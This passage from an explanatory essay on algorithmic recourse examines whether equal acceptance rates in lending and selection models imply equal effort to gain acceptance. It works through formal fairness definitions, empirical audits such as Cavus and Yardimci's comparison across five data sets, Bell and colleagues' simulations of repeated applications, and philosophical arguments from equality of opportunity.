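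Kleinberg and colleagues prove that calibration usually conflicts with two other conditions: that qualified people receive the same average probability in each group, and that unqualified people do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each is qualified. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that when base rates differ, no classifier can satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration together.

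The income example satisfies all of these rules because it has perfect prediction and equal base rates. A real lender will normally break at least one of them.

Calibration also fails to equalise recourse when prediction is imperfect. In the earlier lending example, the bank corrects each score for noise. Among applicants with a corrected estimate of 580, average true creditworthiness is 580 in both groups, so the estimates are calibrated in the sense used for quantities rather than probabilities. The bank accepts half of each group, but the mean shortfalls are 44 for the majority and 35 for the minority. The shortfalls can differ because calibration does not determine how many people in each group have an estimate of 580 rather than 500.

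### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction as fair if it would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. In one of the paper's examples, people of a certain race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to have accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars breaks this rule, because some of these people would have driven another colour, and paid less, if they had been of another race.

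For a classifier that only accepts or rejects, the rule means each person gets the same decision as their counterfactual twin. This rules out the company's policy of promoting only assertive men and unassertive women, which satisfied both parity and equal average recourse. The rule also looks like a promising way to secure fair recourse for individuals.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that it is not enough. Their Proposition 3.4 states that a counterfactually fair classifier can violate both the group and the individual definitions of fair recourse. The proof is a causal model that generates the income example:

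*X* = (2 − *A*) × *U*

Here *A* is the person's group, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and *U* is a background factor with a standard normal distribution. Income *X* equals *U* in group 1 and 2*U* in group 0. The classifier accepts people whose *X* is positive.

Doubling a number does not change its sign, so each person and her twin get the same decision, and the classifier is counterfactually fair. But the twin's distance from the cut-off is either twice or half the person's. Someone in group 1 with *U* = −0.5 needs to raise her income by 0.5, and her twin in group 0 needs to raise it by 1. Every rejected person's shortfall differs from her twin's by this factor of two, so individual fairness of recourse fails throughout the population. Group fairness of recourse fails too, because the groups' mean shortfalls differ.

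Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out in their Remark 3.5 that the counterexample depends on a deterministic classifier. A probabilistic classifier, such as a logistic regression, gives people a lower probability of acceptance the further they are below the cut-off. If that probability is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*X*)), the person with *U* = −0.5 has a 38 percent chance of acceptance in group 1 and 27 percent in group 0. The twins no longer receive the same prediction, so the classifier is not counterfactually fair.

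It therefore matters whether the rule applies to the decision or to the score. If each person and her twin must have the same score, they are equally far below a common cut-off, and the counterexample no longer works. Kusner and colleagues show that the simplest way to equalise their scores is to use only features that group membership does not influence. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that such a classifier gives individually fair recourse if each person and her twin can also take the same actions at the same cost, which equal scores alone do not ensure.

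### Parity at every cut-off

*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) defines strong demographic parity as independence between the score and group membership. The groups then have the same score distribution, so any cut-off gives them the same acceptance rate. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) applies the same condition to numerical predictions.

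Groups with identical cumulative curves have identical mean shortfalls, and an approximate version of the rule also limits the inequality. Jiang and colleagues measure departures from strong parity by the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the area between the two cumulative curves. This distance is also the smallest average number of points by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other's distribution. At any cut-off, the difference in mean shortfall over the whole group cannot exceed this distance, because only the area to the left of the cut-off contributes to the difference.

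In the 600/560 example, the distance between the two distributions is 46.7 points. At the cut-off of 640, where ordinary parity holds, the groups' expected costs differ by 43.3 points. So more than nine-tenths of the distance comes from scores below the cut-off, where a parity test at 640 cannot detect it.

Recourse depends only on the scores below the cut-off, so equalising it doesn't require parity across the whole range. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) derives the most accurate predictions when parity is required in only one tail of the distribution. A bank concerned with recourse would require it in the lower tail.

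All this assumes that a point means the same thing in both groups. The usual methods for achieving strong parity undermine that assumption. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) describes a repair that keeps people in the same order within their group but replaces their values so that every group has the same distribution. For the 600/560 example, the bank can apply the following formula to each score *x* in group 2:

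adjusted score = 600 + (*x* − 560)/2

Group 2's adjusted scores have a mean of 600 and a spread of 40, the same as group 1's. The bank now satisfies parity at every cut-off. But an adjusted score of 640 corresponds to a raw score of 640, so if the bank keeps its cut-off at 640, it accepts the same people as before.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Mean shortfall on the adjusted scale | 51.5 | 51.5 |
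| Raw score needed for acceptance | 640 | 640 |
| Mean shortfall in raw points | 51.5 | 103.0 |

The formula halves every score difference between members of group 2, so they must gain two raw points to gain one adjusted point. If people raise their raw scores by repaying debt, and each point takes $125 as at Ruth's bank, the average rejected person has to repay about $6,400 in group 1 and $12,900 in group 2. The adjustment changes neither sum.

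Moving both groups to a different target distribution also equalises their adjusted shortfalls but not their raw ones. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* derives the most accurate predictions under strong parity from a kind of average of the groups' distributions, called a barycentre. If the two groups are equally large, their barycentre has a mean of 580 and a spread of 60. At a cut-off of 640, moving both groups to it gives each a mean shortfall of 77 adjusted points, while the raw shortfalls remain 51.5 and 103.0.

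With any other cut-off, the adjustment changes decisions, but only as separate cut-offs would, so group 2's mean raw shortfall is still twice group 1's.

Strong parity is more informative when one formula scores everyone. Jiang and colleagues also train a logistic regression with a penalty for differences between the groups' score distributions, and one version does not need a person's group to score her. If such a model gave the groups equal distributions, their equal shortfalls would be informative about recourse, because closing a card or repaying $125 would raise everyone's score (measured before its conversion to a probability) by the same amount. But exact equality is rarely practical when accuracy matters, so *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) proposes an approximate version of strong parity.

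Strong parity also does little to constrain how a person's score compares with her counterfactual twin's. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, considers scores standardised within each group, (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, which satisfy strong parity if the raw scores are normally distributed. How closely a person's standardised score matches her twin's depends on the correlation between her raw score and the one she would have had in the other group. If the correlation is 0.5, someone one standard deviation below her group's mean has a twin who is, on average, only half a standard deviation below the other group's. Data cannot reveal this correlation, because nobody belongs to both groups at once.

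### Equal recourse without equal acceptance

Equal recourse does not imply equal acceptance rates either. Gupta and colleagues call recourse "orthogonal" to rules such as parity and equalised odds. Suppose a bank accepts 90 percent of men and 10 percent of women, and every rejected person is 10 points short. The two groups have the same mean recourse cost, and for any limit on effort, the same share of their rejected members can gain acceptance.

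Recourse can still be equal when acceptance rates are not, even if accepted people are included in the average with a shortfall of zero. If 10 percent of women and 90 percent of men are accepted, and the rejected women are 10 points short while the rejected men are 90 points short, the average shortfall is 9 points in both groups (90 percent of 10 and 10 percent of 90).

A much stricter recourse rule does imply parity. Bounded effort compares the share of each whole group that is rejected but within a given number of points of acceptance. If those shares are equal for *every* number of points, they are equal for a number large enough to include everyone the bank rejects, so the rejection rates match. The two groups' cumulative curves then coincide everywhere below the cut-off, which makes the stricter rule equivalent to parity at every cut-off up to the bank's current one.

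### When a bank cannot have both

Even a bank that can set a separate cut-off for each group may be unable to equalise both acceptance rates and mean shortfalls. If each group's scores are normally distributed, equal acceptance rates make the mean shortfalls proportional to the groups' standard deviations. When the standard deviations differ, no pair of cut-offs can equalise both acceptance rates and mean shortfalls.

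To equalise the shortfalls, the bank must accept a larger share of the group with the wider spread. The difference in acceptance rates is large in the income example, where the spreads are 1 and 2.

| Narrow group accepted | Wide group accepted | Mean shortfall in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 0.80 |
| 22% | 78% | 1.15 |
| 7% | 50% | 1.60 |

In the first row, the company keeps the narrow group's cut-off at the average income and lowers the wide group's to 3.57 below it. Only people with above-average incomes are qualified in this example, so nearly half of those it approves in the wide group are unqualified. In the middle row, the company still approves 50 percent of people overall if the groups are equally large. In the last row, it raises only the narrow group's cut-off.

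All three rows fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin. To equalise the mean shortfalls and still pass, a lender would have to accept at least about 80 percent of the narrow group and almost everyone in the wide group. The rule's tolerance therefore helps only lenient lenders.

In the 600/560 example, the conflict is just as severe. If the bank keeps group 1's cut-off at 640, it has to lower group 2's to about 521 to reduce that group's mean shortfall from 103 to 51.5. It then accepts 16 percent of group 1 and 69 percent of group 2.

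The conflict depends on the groups' score distributions having the same shape, though they need not be normal. In the two-cluster population, accepting 75 percent of each group equalises both acceptance rates and recourse. The result also assumes that the bank accepts the highest scorers in each group. A bank could equalise both figures by accepting some of the wide group's lowest scorers in place of people near the cut-off, but that choice would be hard to justify to the people it passed over. Finally, the result assumes that the bank takes the scores as given, since a different model might produce more similar spreads.

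Whether parity conflicts with equal recourse also depends on how recourse is measured. If the credit card company approves exactly the qualified people, it achieves both parity and equal social burden. The conflict arises only if the measure also includes the recourse of unqualified people.

The result's main assumption is that gaining a point takes the same effort in both groups. If it takes the wide group half as much effort as the narrow group, parity already equalises the mean recourse costs in these examples, and the adjusted scale, on which group 2's points count half, is the right one for comparing effort. If it takes the wide group twice as much effort, the conflict is worse, and the company would have to approve virtually everyone in the wide group to match the mean recourse cost of a narrow group with a 50 percent approval rate.

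## What experiments have found

Researchers have found unequal recourse in credit records, census data and simulations. But many of their classifiers accepted one group more often than the other, so the results don't show how unequal recourse is when acceptance rates match. The study closest to a direct test on real data used a sample of 1,000 credit card customers, and its classifier rejected very few of them. A simulation of repeated applications gives more precise numbers, but they depend on assumptions about how people respond to rejection.

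### Men and women at the same predicted risk

Ustun and colleagues made one of the earliest comparisons, using the German credit data on 1,000 borrowers. They trained a logistic regression that did not use gender, so a man and a woman with otherwise identical features got the same prediction. They compared the difficulty of recourse for men and women who had a similar predicted risk and the same actual outcome (good or bad customer).

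Recourse costs differed between men and women even when they were matched on predicted risk. A logistic regression converts scores into probabilities by a fixed formula, so two people with the same predicted risk fall equally far below the cut-off. The difference in cost must therefore come from how hard it is for each person to gain points.

Ustun and colleagues list the options for one matched pair, a woman who wants to borrow $7,432 over 36 months and a man who wants $15,857 over the same period. Both were good customers whom the model rejected. If each gets a telephone (a feature in these data), the model would approve her for $912 over 7 months and him for $3,684 over 21 months. Her loan would shrink by 88 percent and his by 77 percent, though he would give up more dollars. It is hard to say who has the better recourse, and someone who needs $7,432 may not regard a loan of $912 as recourse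 at all.

They do not report what share of men and women the model accepted, so we cannot tell whether it satisfied demographic parity.

In another experiment, they held the overall acceptance rate constant. Using data on 150,000 borrowers, they trained one model on people of all ages and another only on people aged 35 and over, and set the cut-offs so that each model approved 10 percent of people. They measured the difficulty of recourse by the feature that had to move furthest, in percentiles of the population. For the median rejected young adult, that feature had to move 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second. The gap between the models was smaller for other age groups.

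So two models with the same overall acceptance rate can offer one group very different recourse. But Ustun and colleagues do not report what share of young adults each model approved, so the second model may have approved fewer of them as well as leaving the rest further from approval.

### A sample with nearly equal acceptance rates

Sharma and colleagues described burden, their name for mean recourse cost, as a more nuanced version of measures like demographic parity. Van Rosmalen, van der Steen and colleagues tested that claim in *Bursting the Burden Bubble?* (2022), using two artificial data sets of 80 people each and a sample of 1,000 credit card customers from Taiwan.

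| Data | Acceptance rates | Ratio | Mean recourse costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First artificial set (group 0, group 1) | 50.0%, 50.0% | 1.00 | 11.6, 4.65 | 2.49 |
| Second artificial set (group 0, group 1) | 57.1%, 66.7% | 0.86 | 3.31, 11.0 | 0.30 |
| Taiwanese customers (women, men) | 96.7%, 94.8% | 1.02 | 1.38, 0.94 | 1.47 |

In the first artificial data set, demographic parity holds exactly, but one group's rejected members are two and a half times as far from acceptance as the other's. In the second, the group with the lower acceptance rate has less than a third of the other's mean recourse cost. Van Rosmalen and colleagues placed the clusters of points by hand to make parity and recourse cost disagree, so they show that such disagreements are possible but not that they are common.

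The Taiwanese sample is more interesting because nobody designed it to show a gap in recourse. The classifier did not use gender and accepted women slightly more often than men, yet the mean recourse cost was 47 percent higher for rejected women than for rejected men, a difference that demographic parity would miss.

The result depends on very few people. The classifier rejected 3.3 percent of the women and 5.2 percent of the men, or between 33 and 52 people altogether. It was also no more useful than approving everyone: it was right 78 percent of the time, and about 22 percent of the customers in the full data set defaulted, so approving everyone would be about as accurate.

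The distances are uncertain too. Van Rosmalen and colleagues searched for the nearest accepted profiles with Sharma and colleagues' software, which uses random mutation and may miss them. They let the software change any of the 19 features, including past payment records, which customers cannot change. They warn that any difference they found in this sample could be a measurement error.

The gap also disappears when measured by expected cost over the whole group (mean cost times rejection rate), which is 0.046 for women and 0.049 for men. The classifier's acceptance rate was two percentage points higher for women, which was enough to offset the 47 percent difference in mean cost.

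### Five data sets and three search methods

Cavus and Yardimci published a much broader comparison in November 2026. They used five data sets and named one group in each as unprivileged.

| Data | People | Unprivileged group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 800 | Women and men who are not single | Single men |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 7,000 | Women | Men |
| US home-equity credit (FICO) | 7,000 | Credit history under 15 years | 15 years or more |
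| Give Me Credit | 25,000 | Under 35 | 35 and over |
| Adult | 32,561 | Women | Men |

The researchers trained three kinds of model on each data set: a logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a gradient boosting machine (which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors). They then used three search methods to look for a counterfactual explanation for each of up to 50 rejected people per group.

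What-If finds the most similar person in the training data whom the model would accept and recommends that person's profile. NICE also starts from such a person but substitutes features one at a time so that as few as possible have to change. MOC evolves artificial profiles by mutation and selection, and Cavus and Yardimci used the closest accepted profile it found.

This produced 3,357 counterfactuals across nine combinations of model and search method, an average of 373 rejected people per combination from all five data sets. The German data had only 14 rejected people in the unprivileged group and 22 in the privileged group.

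Cavus and Yardimci compared the groups on the distance to the counterfactual, the number of features it changes, and the margin by which it clears the cut-off. The first two are proxies for effort. The third measures how securely the new profile would be accepted, so a large margin means the method recommended more change than necessary.

The kind of model made little difference to the gaps between groups, and the differences were not statistically significant on any of the three measures. Distance came close, with *p* = 0.058 (the probability of differences at least this large if the models did not really differ), so a larger study might find an effect. Exceptions included the Taiwanese data, where recommendations for women changed 0.78 more features than those for men under logistic regression, but only 0.15 more under gradient boosting.

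The search method mattered more. The gaps in distance and margin differed significantly between methods (*p* = 0.014 and 0.004). They were largest under What-If, while MOC left almost no gap in distance or in the number of features changed on any data set. Cavus and Yardimci suggest that methods which copy real people put a group at a disadvantage when the data contain few accepted people who resemble the group's rejected members. MOC can instead construct profiles that match nobody in the data.

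A search method gives auditors only an upper bound on a person's recourse cost. If What-If finds a gap between women and men and MOC finds none for the same classifier, the gap comes from What-If's recommendations rather than the classifier's rule. The gap still harms women if the bank sends them those recommendations, but the bank can fix it by sending better ones, without changing the classifier.

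### Recourse after corrections for unequal acceptance

Cavus and Yardimci also tried to make the models' decisions fairer by changing the training data in three ways. Reweighting gives more influence to people from groups with less favourable outcomes. Uniform resampling duplicates people from under-represented groups. Preferential resampling duplicates or discards people near the boundary between acceptance and rejection, where the model is least certain.

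The next table gives the ratio of the unprivileged group's acceptance rate to the other group's, showing the lowest and highest values among the three models. Cavus and Yardimci treat ratios from 0.80 to 1.25 as acceptable, following the four-fifths rule.

| Data | No correction | Reweighting | Uniform resampling | Preferential resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.86–1.00 | 0.97–1.05 | 0.93–1.08 | 1.02–1.14 |
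| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.57–0.72 | 0.67–0.78 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.82–1.14 |
| Home-equity credit | 1.65–1.78 | 1.12–1.26 | 1.22–1.40 | 1.12–1.32 |
| Give Me Credit | 0.96–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.99–1.01 |
| Adult | 0.32–0.33 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.48–0.60 | 0.92–1.12 |

Without correction, 6 of the 15 models fell within the acceptable range. Reweighting and uniform resampling each raised this to only 8, while preferential resampling raised it to 14. On the Adult data, the reweighted models still accepted women at about 60 percent of the rate for men.

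Uniform resampling raised the average gap in distance from 0.0076 to 0.0125, slightly more than reweighting, which raised it to 0.0121. Both methods also widened the average gap in margin, from 0.200 to 0.234 and 0.270. Nearly half of these models did not have equal acceptance rates even by the generous four-fifths standard, so the results don't show that equal acceptance makes recourse less equal.

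The distance is an average over all features, so on a data set with 20 features, an extra 0.0045 equals moving one feature by only 9 percent of its range.

Preferential resampling looks like the exception, since it improved parity and also reduced the gap in margin to 0.093. Its gap in the number of features changed was 0.144. Cavus and Yardimci call the method promising, which seems fair, but across the four treatments only distance differed by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.0016, compared with 0.58 for margin and 0.71 for features).

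Preferential resampling also made the models less fair by another standard. On the Adult data, the uncorrected models accepted qualified women at 91 to 93 percent of the rate for qualified men. After resampling, they accepted qualified women at 1.6 to 1.8 times the rate for qualified men, a disparity in the opposite direction and well outside the acceptable range.

A further difficulty lies in how Cavus and Yardimci define a gap:

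gap = max(0, unprivileged group's mean − other group's mean)

The gap counts as zero when the unprivileged group needs less effort. If women need to move 0.02 further than men on one data set and 0.02 less on another, the average gap is 0.01, although neither sex is worse off overall.

Chance can also produce a positive average gap. If two groups were equal and random variation gave the measured differences a standard deviation of 0.019, the average gap would still be about 0.0076, the same as for the uncorrected models. With 50 people in each group, individual distances would need a standard deviation of only about 0.095 to produce that much variation. A positive average is therefore weak evidence that the unprivileged groups are worse off.

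The choice of which group to call unprivileged also matters. In the home-equity data, the uncorrected models accepted people with short credit histories about 1.7 times as often as people with long ones, even though lenders usually prefer a long history. If the people with long histories also had worse recourse, this measure would show no gap.

### Subgroups in the Adult data

Kavouras and colleagues audited subgroups in the Adult data without requiring equal acceptance rates. They trained an ordinary logistic regression on 70 percent of the data and audited it on the rest. Cavus and Yardimci trained an uncorrected model of the same type on the Adult data, and it accepted women at a third of the men's rate.

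Von Kügelgen and colleagues' causal case study and one of Barrainkua and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation.

Kavouras and colleagues' experiment does show how easily an audit's settings can hide or create a gap. Among the sales workers in their forties, the best single action worked for 40 percent of the rejected men and 7 percent of the rejected women. If an auditor measures how much change it would take to get 30 percent of each sex accepted, this subgroup therefore ties for most unfair. If the target is 70 percent, the subgroup counts as perfectly fair, because no action works for that many of either sex.

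The method also considers only changes to features that appear in a subgroup's description. Since age and occupation define the sales workers, the audit considered only changing occupation and growing older. It did not consider working longer hours or moving to a different type of employer, which were among the actions that worked for clerical workers in another subgroup. Some of the women in sales may therefore have had recourse that the audit could not find.

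Earlier statistical audits had reported only subgroups in which women were worse off. Kavouras and colleagues also found some in which men were worse off, such as never-married white people in their forties. They argue that results for large groups can hide such cases, and that auditing small enough subgroups can reveal them.

But small subgroups are more prone to chance results. The percentages for the sales workers correspond to 78 rejected men, 31 of whom would have succeeded by moving into management. With so few people, a percentage can easily be off by five or ten points. When 12,880 subgroups are ranked, some will be near the top by luck, so an auditor should check the worst cases on fresh data before acting on them.

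### Repeated applications for limited places

All these studies examine a single round of decisions. In practice, a rejected person acts and applies again later, when the cut-off may have moved. Bell and colleagues simulated this process for applicants competing for a fixed number of places.

The simulation starts with 1,000 people, each scored by the average of two features. The 100 highest scorers get places and leave. The rest learn what score would have been enough, some of them try to improve, and 100 newcomers join them for the next round. This continues for 20 rounds, and Bell and colleagues averaged the results of 100 runs.

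The cut-off at each step is the lowest score that won a place, so it depends on the other candidates' scores. Someone can follow the advice exactly and find that the cut-off has risen in the meantime.

Every simulation of this kind needs a rule for how people respond to rejection. *The Game Of Recourse* (Bell, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2024) describes the rules available in the underlying software. In the main experiments, people were less likely to act when the required change was large, just as a borrower may be more willing to try to raise a credit score by 20 points than by 200. Those who acted could overshoot the target or fall short of it.

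The starting scores come from the two-cluster population described earlier. The disadvantaged group's low-scoring cluster starts between zero and three standard deviations below the other group's. Because the groups share a high-scoring cluster, the ratio of their acceptance rates stayed close to 1 however far apart the low-scoring clusters started.

Bell and colleagues introduce two measures, both of which count only people who were rejected at first and accepted later.

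- **Effort-to-recourse** is the average total change that these people made before they got in. The effort ratio divides the disadvantaged group's figure by the advantaged group's.
- **Time-to-recourse** is the average number of steps between first rejection and acceptance. The delay is the disadvantaged group's figure minus the advantaged group's.

When both groups made the same effort at each step, on average, the results were as follows.

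| Starting gap, in standard deviations | Effort ratio | Delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 1.57 |

When the gap was widest, members of the disadvantaged group had to improve by 64 percent more than members of the other group and waited about 1.5 steps longer.

In their model, Bell and colleagues then varied how much effort the disadvantaged group made at each step. With twice as much effort, the delay at the widest gap disappeared and the group's members got in slightly sooner (by 0.17 steps), but they put in 61 percent more effort in total. With half as much effort, the delay grew to 2.5 steps.

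Averages that count only successful applicants could hide the worst cases, since they leave out people who try for 20 steps and never get in. Bell and colleagues also ran the comparison with these people's effort included and reached the same findings. The measures still treat equal improvements in score as equal effort, so they would not detect a group for whom each point is harder to gain.

These figures come from the 2024 preprint. The published version, *How Much Effort Is Enough?* (Bell, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025), calls the standard behind the measures "effort-aware fairness", because groups may not be equally able to act on the advice they get.

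### Selection within groups

As a remedy, Bell and colleagues propose circumstance-normalised selection, which ranks each group separately and gives it places in proportion to its size. If the groups are equally large, the top 50 people in each get places at every step.

This reduced the effort ratio from 1.64 to 1.21 and the delay from 1.57 steps to 0.04 when the groups made equal effort and the starting gap was widest. The next table shows the results for the same starting gap when the groups made unequal effort.

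| Disadvantaged group's effort per step | Effort ratio, common ranking | Effort ratio, separate rankings | Delay, common ranking | Delay, separate rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the other group's | 1.43 | 0.98 | 2.53 | −0.03 |
| Equal | 1.64 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Twice the other group's | 1.61 | 1.67 | −0.17 | −0.05 |

The improvement from ranking the groups separately may seem surprising, because acceptance rates were already nearly equal. If a common ranking gave each group exactly 50 places at a step, separate rankings would select the same 100 people. The improvement must therefore come from steps at which the common ranking did not quite divide the places equally.

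A small departure from parity can accompany a larger gap in recourse, because parity counts everyone who is accepted, while recourse concerns only those who were previously rejected. Suppose 40 people from each group's high-scoring cluster get places at once, and the remaining 20 places go to people who are reapplying. If the advantaged group gets 51 places and the disadvantaged group 49, the ratio of acceptances is 0.96, which almost any auditor would accept. But among people reapplying, the groups get 11 and 9 places, a ratio of 0.82. Bell and colleagues do not break down their results this way, so this is only a plausible explanation.

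Separate rankings remove the delay almost entirely, whatever effort the groups make. This is probably because they create two queues, with the same number of people joining each queue and the same number leaving it. The average wait is therefore about the same in both, however low the scores are in one of them.

However, if two groups wait equally long but one works twice as hard at every step, that group does more work in total. This is why the effort ratio rose slightly, from 1.61 to 1.67, when the disadvantaged group tried harder. With no starting gap, it rose from 1.06 to 1.37. Bell and colleagues describe the method as an improvement in this case too, but according to their table it improves only the timing.

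Bell and colleagues compared the method with counterfactual data augmentation, in which the modeller retrains the classifier at each step on data expanded with the profiles that rejected people were told to aim for. With equal effort and the widest gap, augmentation reduced the effort ratio to 1.24 but increased the delay to 2.48 steps. They suspect that augmentation moves the decision boundary closer to rejected people, so more of them cross it and competition increases. Using both methods reduced the effort ratio to 1.06 and the delay to 0.02 steps, and they recommend the combination.

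They also tried Gupta and colleagues' method, which moves the boundary so that the two groups' rejected members are equally far from it on average. In one experiment, the boundary gradually rotated until people had to *lower* both of their feature values to be accepted. The method was slow, so they ran it only 10 times for each setting, but the result illustrates how a rule designed for a single decision can behave very differently when a selector applies it repeatedly.

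### Missing records of real recourse

None of these experiments observed anyone obtaining recourse. Bell and colleagues know of no public data set that records it. They write that recourse for rejected loan applicants, the standard example in this field, does not seem to exist outside the literature. The closest they found are the reason codes that US lenders send to rejected applicants, which are as vague as Ruth's notice.

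Researchers rely on data collected for other purposes. The Adult data come from the 1994 US census, and the German data describe borrowers at a single point in their dealings with a bank. Analysts can use these data to calculate how far people were from acceptance, but not to find out whether they tried to reach it, whether they succeeded or how long it took.

Most studies also assume that people take the route that requires the least change. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima point out that nobody had verified this assumption empirically. In *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that researchers had not seriously tested cost functions, either by computation or with people.

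Simulations have to use assumptions where data are missing. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that very little is known about how people respond to recommendations, so they made their software adjustable. The software does not model people giving up, because someone who drops out does not affect the cut-off, but dropouts would affect a comparison between groups. If the people furthest from acceptance stop applying, and more of them belong to one group, the average time and effort among that group's successful applicants will make its members' prospects look better than they are.

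Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, in *Effort-aware Fairness*, come somewhat closer to real behaviour by estimating effort from how people's features have changed over time, using data from criminal justice and personal finance. This measures the effort people have already made, but not how they respond to a rejection or to advice about it.

Lenders may already hold much of the missing data. A bank that keeps its old applications could follow everyone it rejected in a given year and record who applied again, what had changed, how many months had passed and what it decided the second time. It would also have to count the people who never came back and ask them why, since some will have found a loan elsewhere or no longer needed one, and others will have concluded that they had no chance.

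## Is unequal recourse unfair when acceptance rates are equal?

It can be, depending mainly on why one group must change more to be accepted and on how we compare people's effort. Equal acceptance rates don't settle the question, because an institution can achieve them without reducing how much anyone must change to be accepted.

Bell and colleagues' example of two students, Anne and Dawn, is a good test case. Both are rejected from their school's gifted programme, then work hard and improve a great deal. Anne gets in on her next attempt, but Dawn is rejected three more times.

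Suppose the programme accepts everyone who scores 600 or more, which admits 30 percent of students from better-off families like Anne's and 30 percent from poorer families like Dawn's. Scores in each group are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 40 in Anne's group and 80 in Dawn's. Each girl is at the sixtieth percentile of her own group, so Anne scores 589 and is 11 points short, while Dawn scores 578 and is 22 points short.

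### The argument for calling it unfair

Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that if members of one protected group have to work harder than similar members of another to reach the same goal, this violates equality of opportunity. Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) set out the several versions of that ideal for computer scientists in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*.

Formal equality of opportunity requires an institution to choose the best-qualified people, however they became qualified, and to ignore irrelevant facts about them, such as their sex or their parents' rank. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society in which any child may compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. That society satisfies formal equality of opportunity. Substantive equality of opportunity also requires that people have a fair chance to become qualified.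 Luck egalitarians, who hold one version of this view, think that people's choices may affect how well they do but that their unchosen circumstances should not.

Anne and Dawn take the same test and face the same cut-off, so if the test is accurate, Dawn has no complaint under the formal version. The argument that she is worse treated needs a substantive version, which Bell and colleagues adopt. It has four premises:

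1. People can change what an institution judges them on, and this ability is valuable.
2. We can compare the effort of changing across groups, and one group needs more of it.
3. That group's longer distance comes largely from circumstances its members did not choose.
4. The institution that decides, and not only society, owes people a comparable route to acceptance.

### Why people need recourse

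Gupta and colleagues hold that recourse is valuable because it gives people agency. They argue that if a decision that seriously affects us depends on things we cannot realistically change, it takes away our agency and is unjust for that reason, whether or not it also discriminates.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) develop this idea in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* with the example of someone who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. Being rejected for the loan disrupts the whole plan. People can plan this far ahead only if they can expect to put things right when a step fails.

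They therefore treat recourse as what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls a robust good, one that provides a benefit across many possible situations as well as the actual one. A friend, for example, favours you now and would still favour you if your luck changed. Similarly, someone with recourse could get harmful decisions reversed in a range of situations, even if she never needs to. Knowing this gives her peace of mind and a reason to trust the institutions around her. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add that readers who start from human dignity will reach the same conclusion, since many Kantian philosophers base dignity on the capacity to set goals and direct one's own life.

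However, some people cannot make the changes. Two of Ruth's options at the bank were to open a savings account and to open a retirement account, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano doubt that an undocumented immigrant could do either. They also mention a would-be pilot with poor eyesight who might need risky surgery to qualify. Recommending the surgery could imply that he has only himself to blame if he refuses. They suggest limiting the burden of any recourse that a system recommends. Counting the people whose recourse would exceed that limit would then show where the problem is too large for individuals to solve.

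Advice can also fail because the cut-off moves, as it did in the simulation of repeated applications. If routes to acceptance are this unreliable, requiring them to be equal may seem pointless.

But a rising cut-off does more harm to people with further to go. Suppose Anne and Dawn each gain three points a month. With a fixed cut-off, Anne needs just under four months and Dawn just over seven. If competition raises the cut-off by one point a month, Anne needs five and a half months and Dawn needs eleven. The increase adds about two months to Anne's wait and nearly four to Dawn's.

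Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would use two principles from criminal law to protect people when rules change. American law does not let a new statute disadvantage someone for what she did before it passed. By analogy, anyone who follows the advice before a stated expiry date should get the promised result, even if the rules have since changed. Under a European principle, *lex mitior*, the milder of the old and new rules would apply. A bank could adopt either rule at some cost. A gifted programme with a fixed number of places would find it harder, because each place it gives under the old cut-off leaves one fewer for new applicants.

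These arguments support giving everyone some recourse, but they don't show that everyone's recourse must be equal. Dawn can still plan her life around gaining 22 points. *From Explanation to Recommendation* judges recourse by the capability approach, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, which looks at what people are actually able to do and become. This standard need not require equality either. On one reading of the paper, we would first check whether Dawn has a real chance of getting in, rather than whether Anne's is better.

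Gupta and colleagues argue for equality on the ground that a system might offer one group token recourse while covertly discriminating against it. They imagine a lender that tells a rejected small-business owner to double her net worth, and tells applicants from another group to take an inexpensive course in money management. Everyone has a route to acceptance on paper, but hers is close to worthless. This is a strong objection to extreme gaps but a weaker one to a gap of 11 points, so the case for equality in Dawn's situation rests on the other premises.

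### Group averages and individual complaints

The second premise concerns groups, but individuals make the effort. In the income example, the mean shortfall is twice as large in the group with the wider spread, but that difference is a poor guide to how any particular pair of people compares. If we pick one rejected person at random from each group, the person from the group with the wider spread is further from approval only about 70 percent of the time.

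A wide spread also has advantages for the group, because it places more members far above the cut-off. Accepted students from Anne's group clear the gifted programme's cut-off by 25 points on average, and those from Dawn's group by 51. If the programme raised its cut-off to 625, it would accept about 13 percent of Anne's group and 20 percent of Dawn's. Someone who cares about how groups fare might conclude that the advantages at the top make up for the disadvantages at the bottom.

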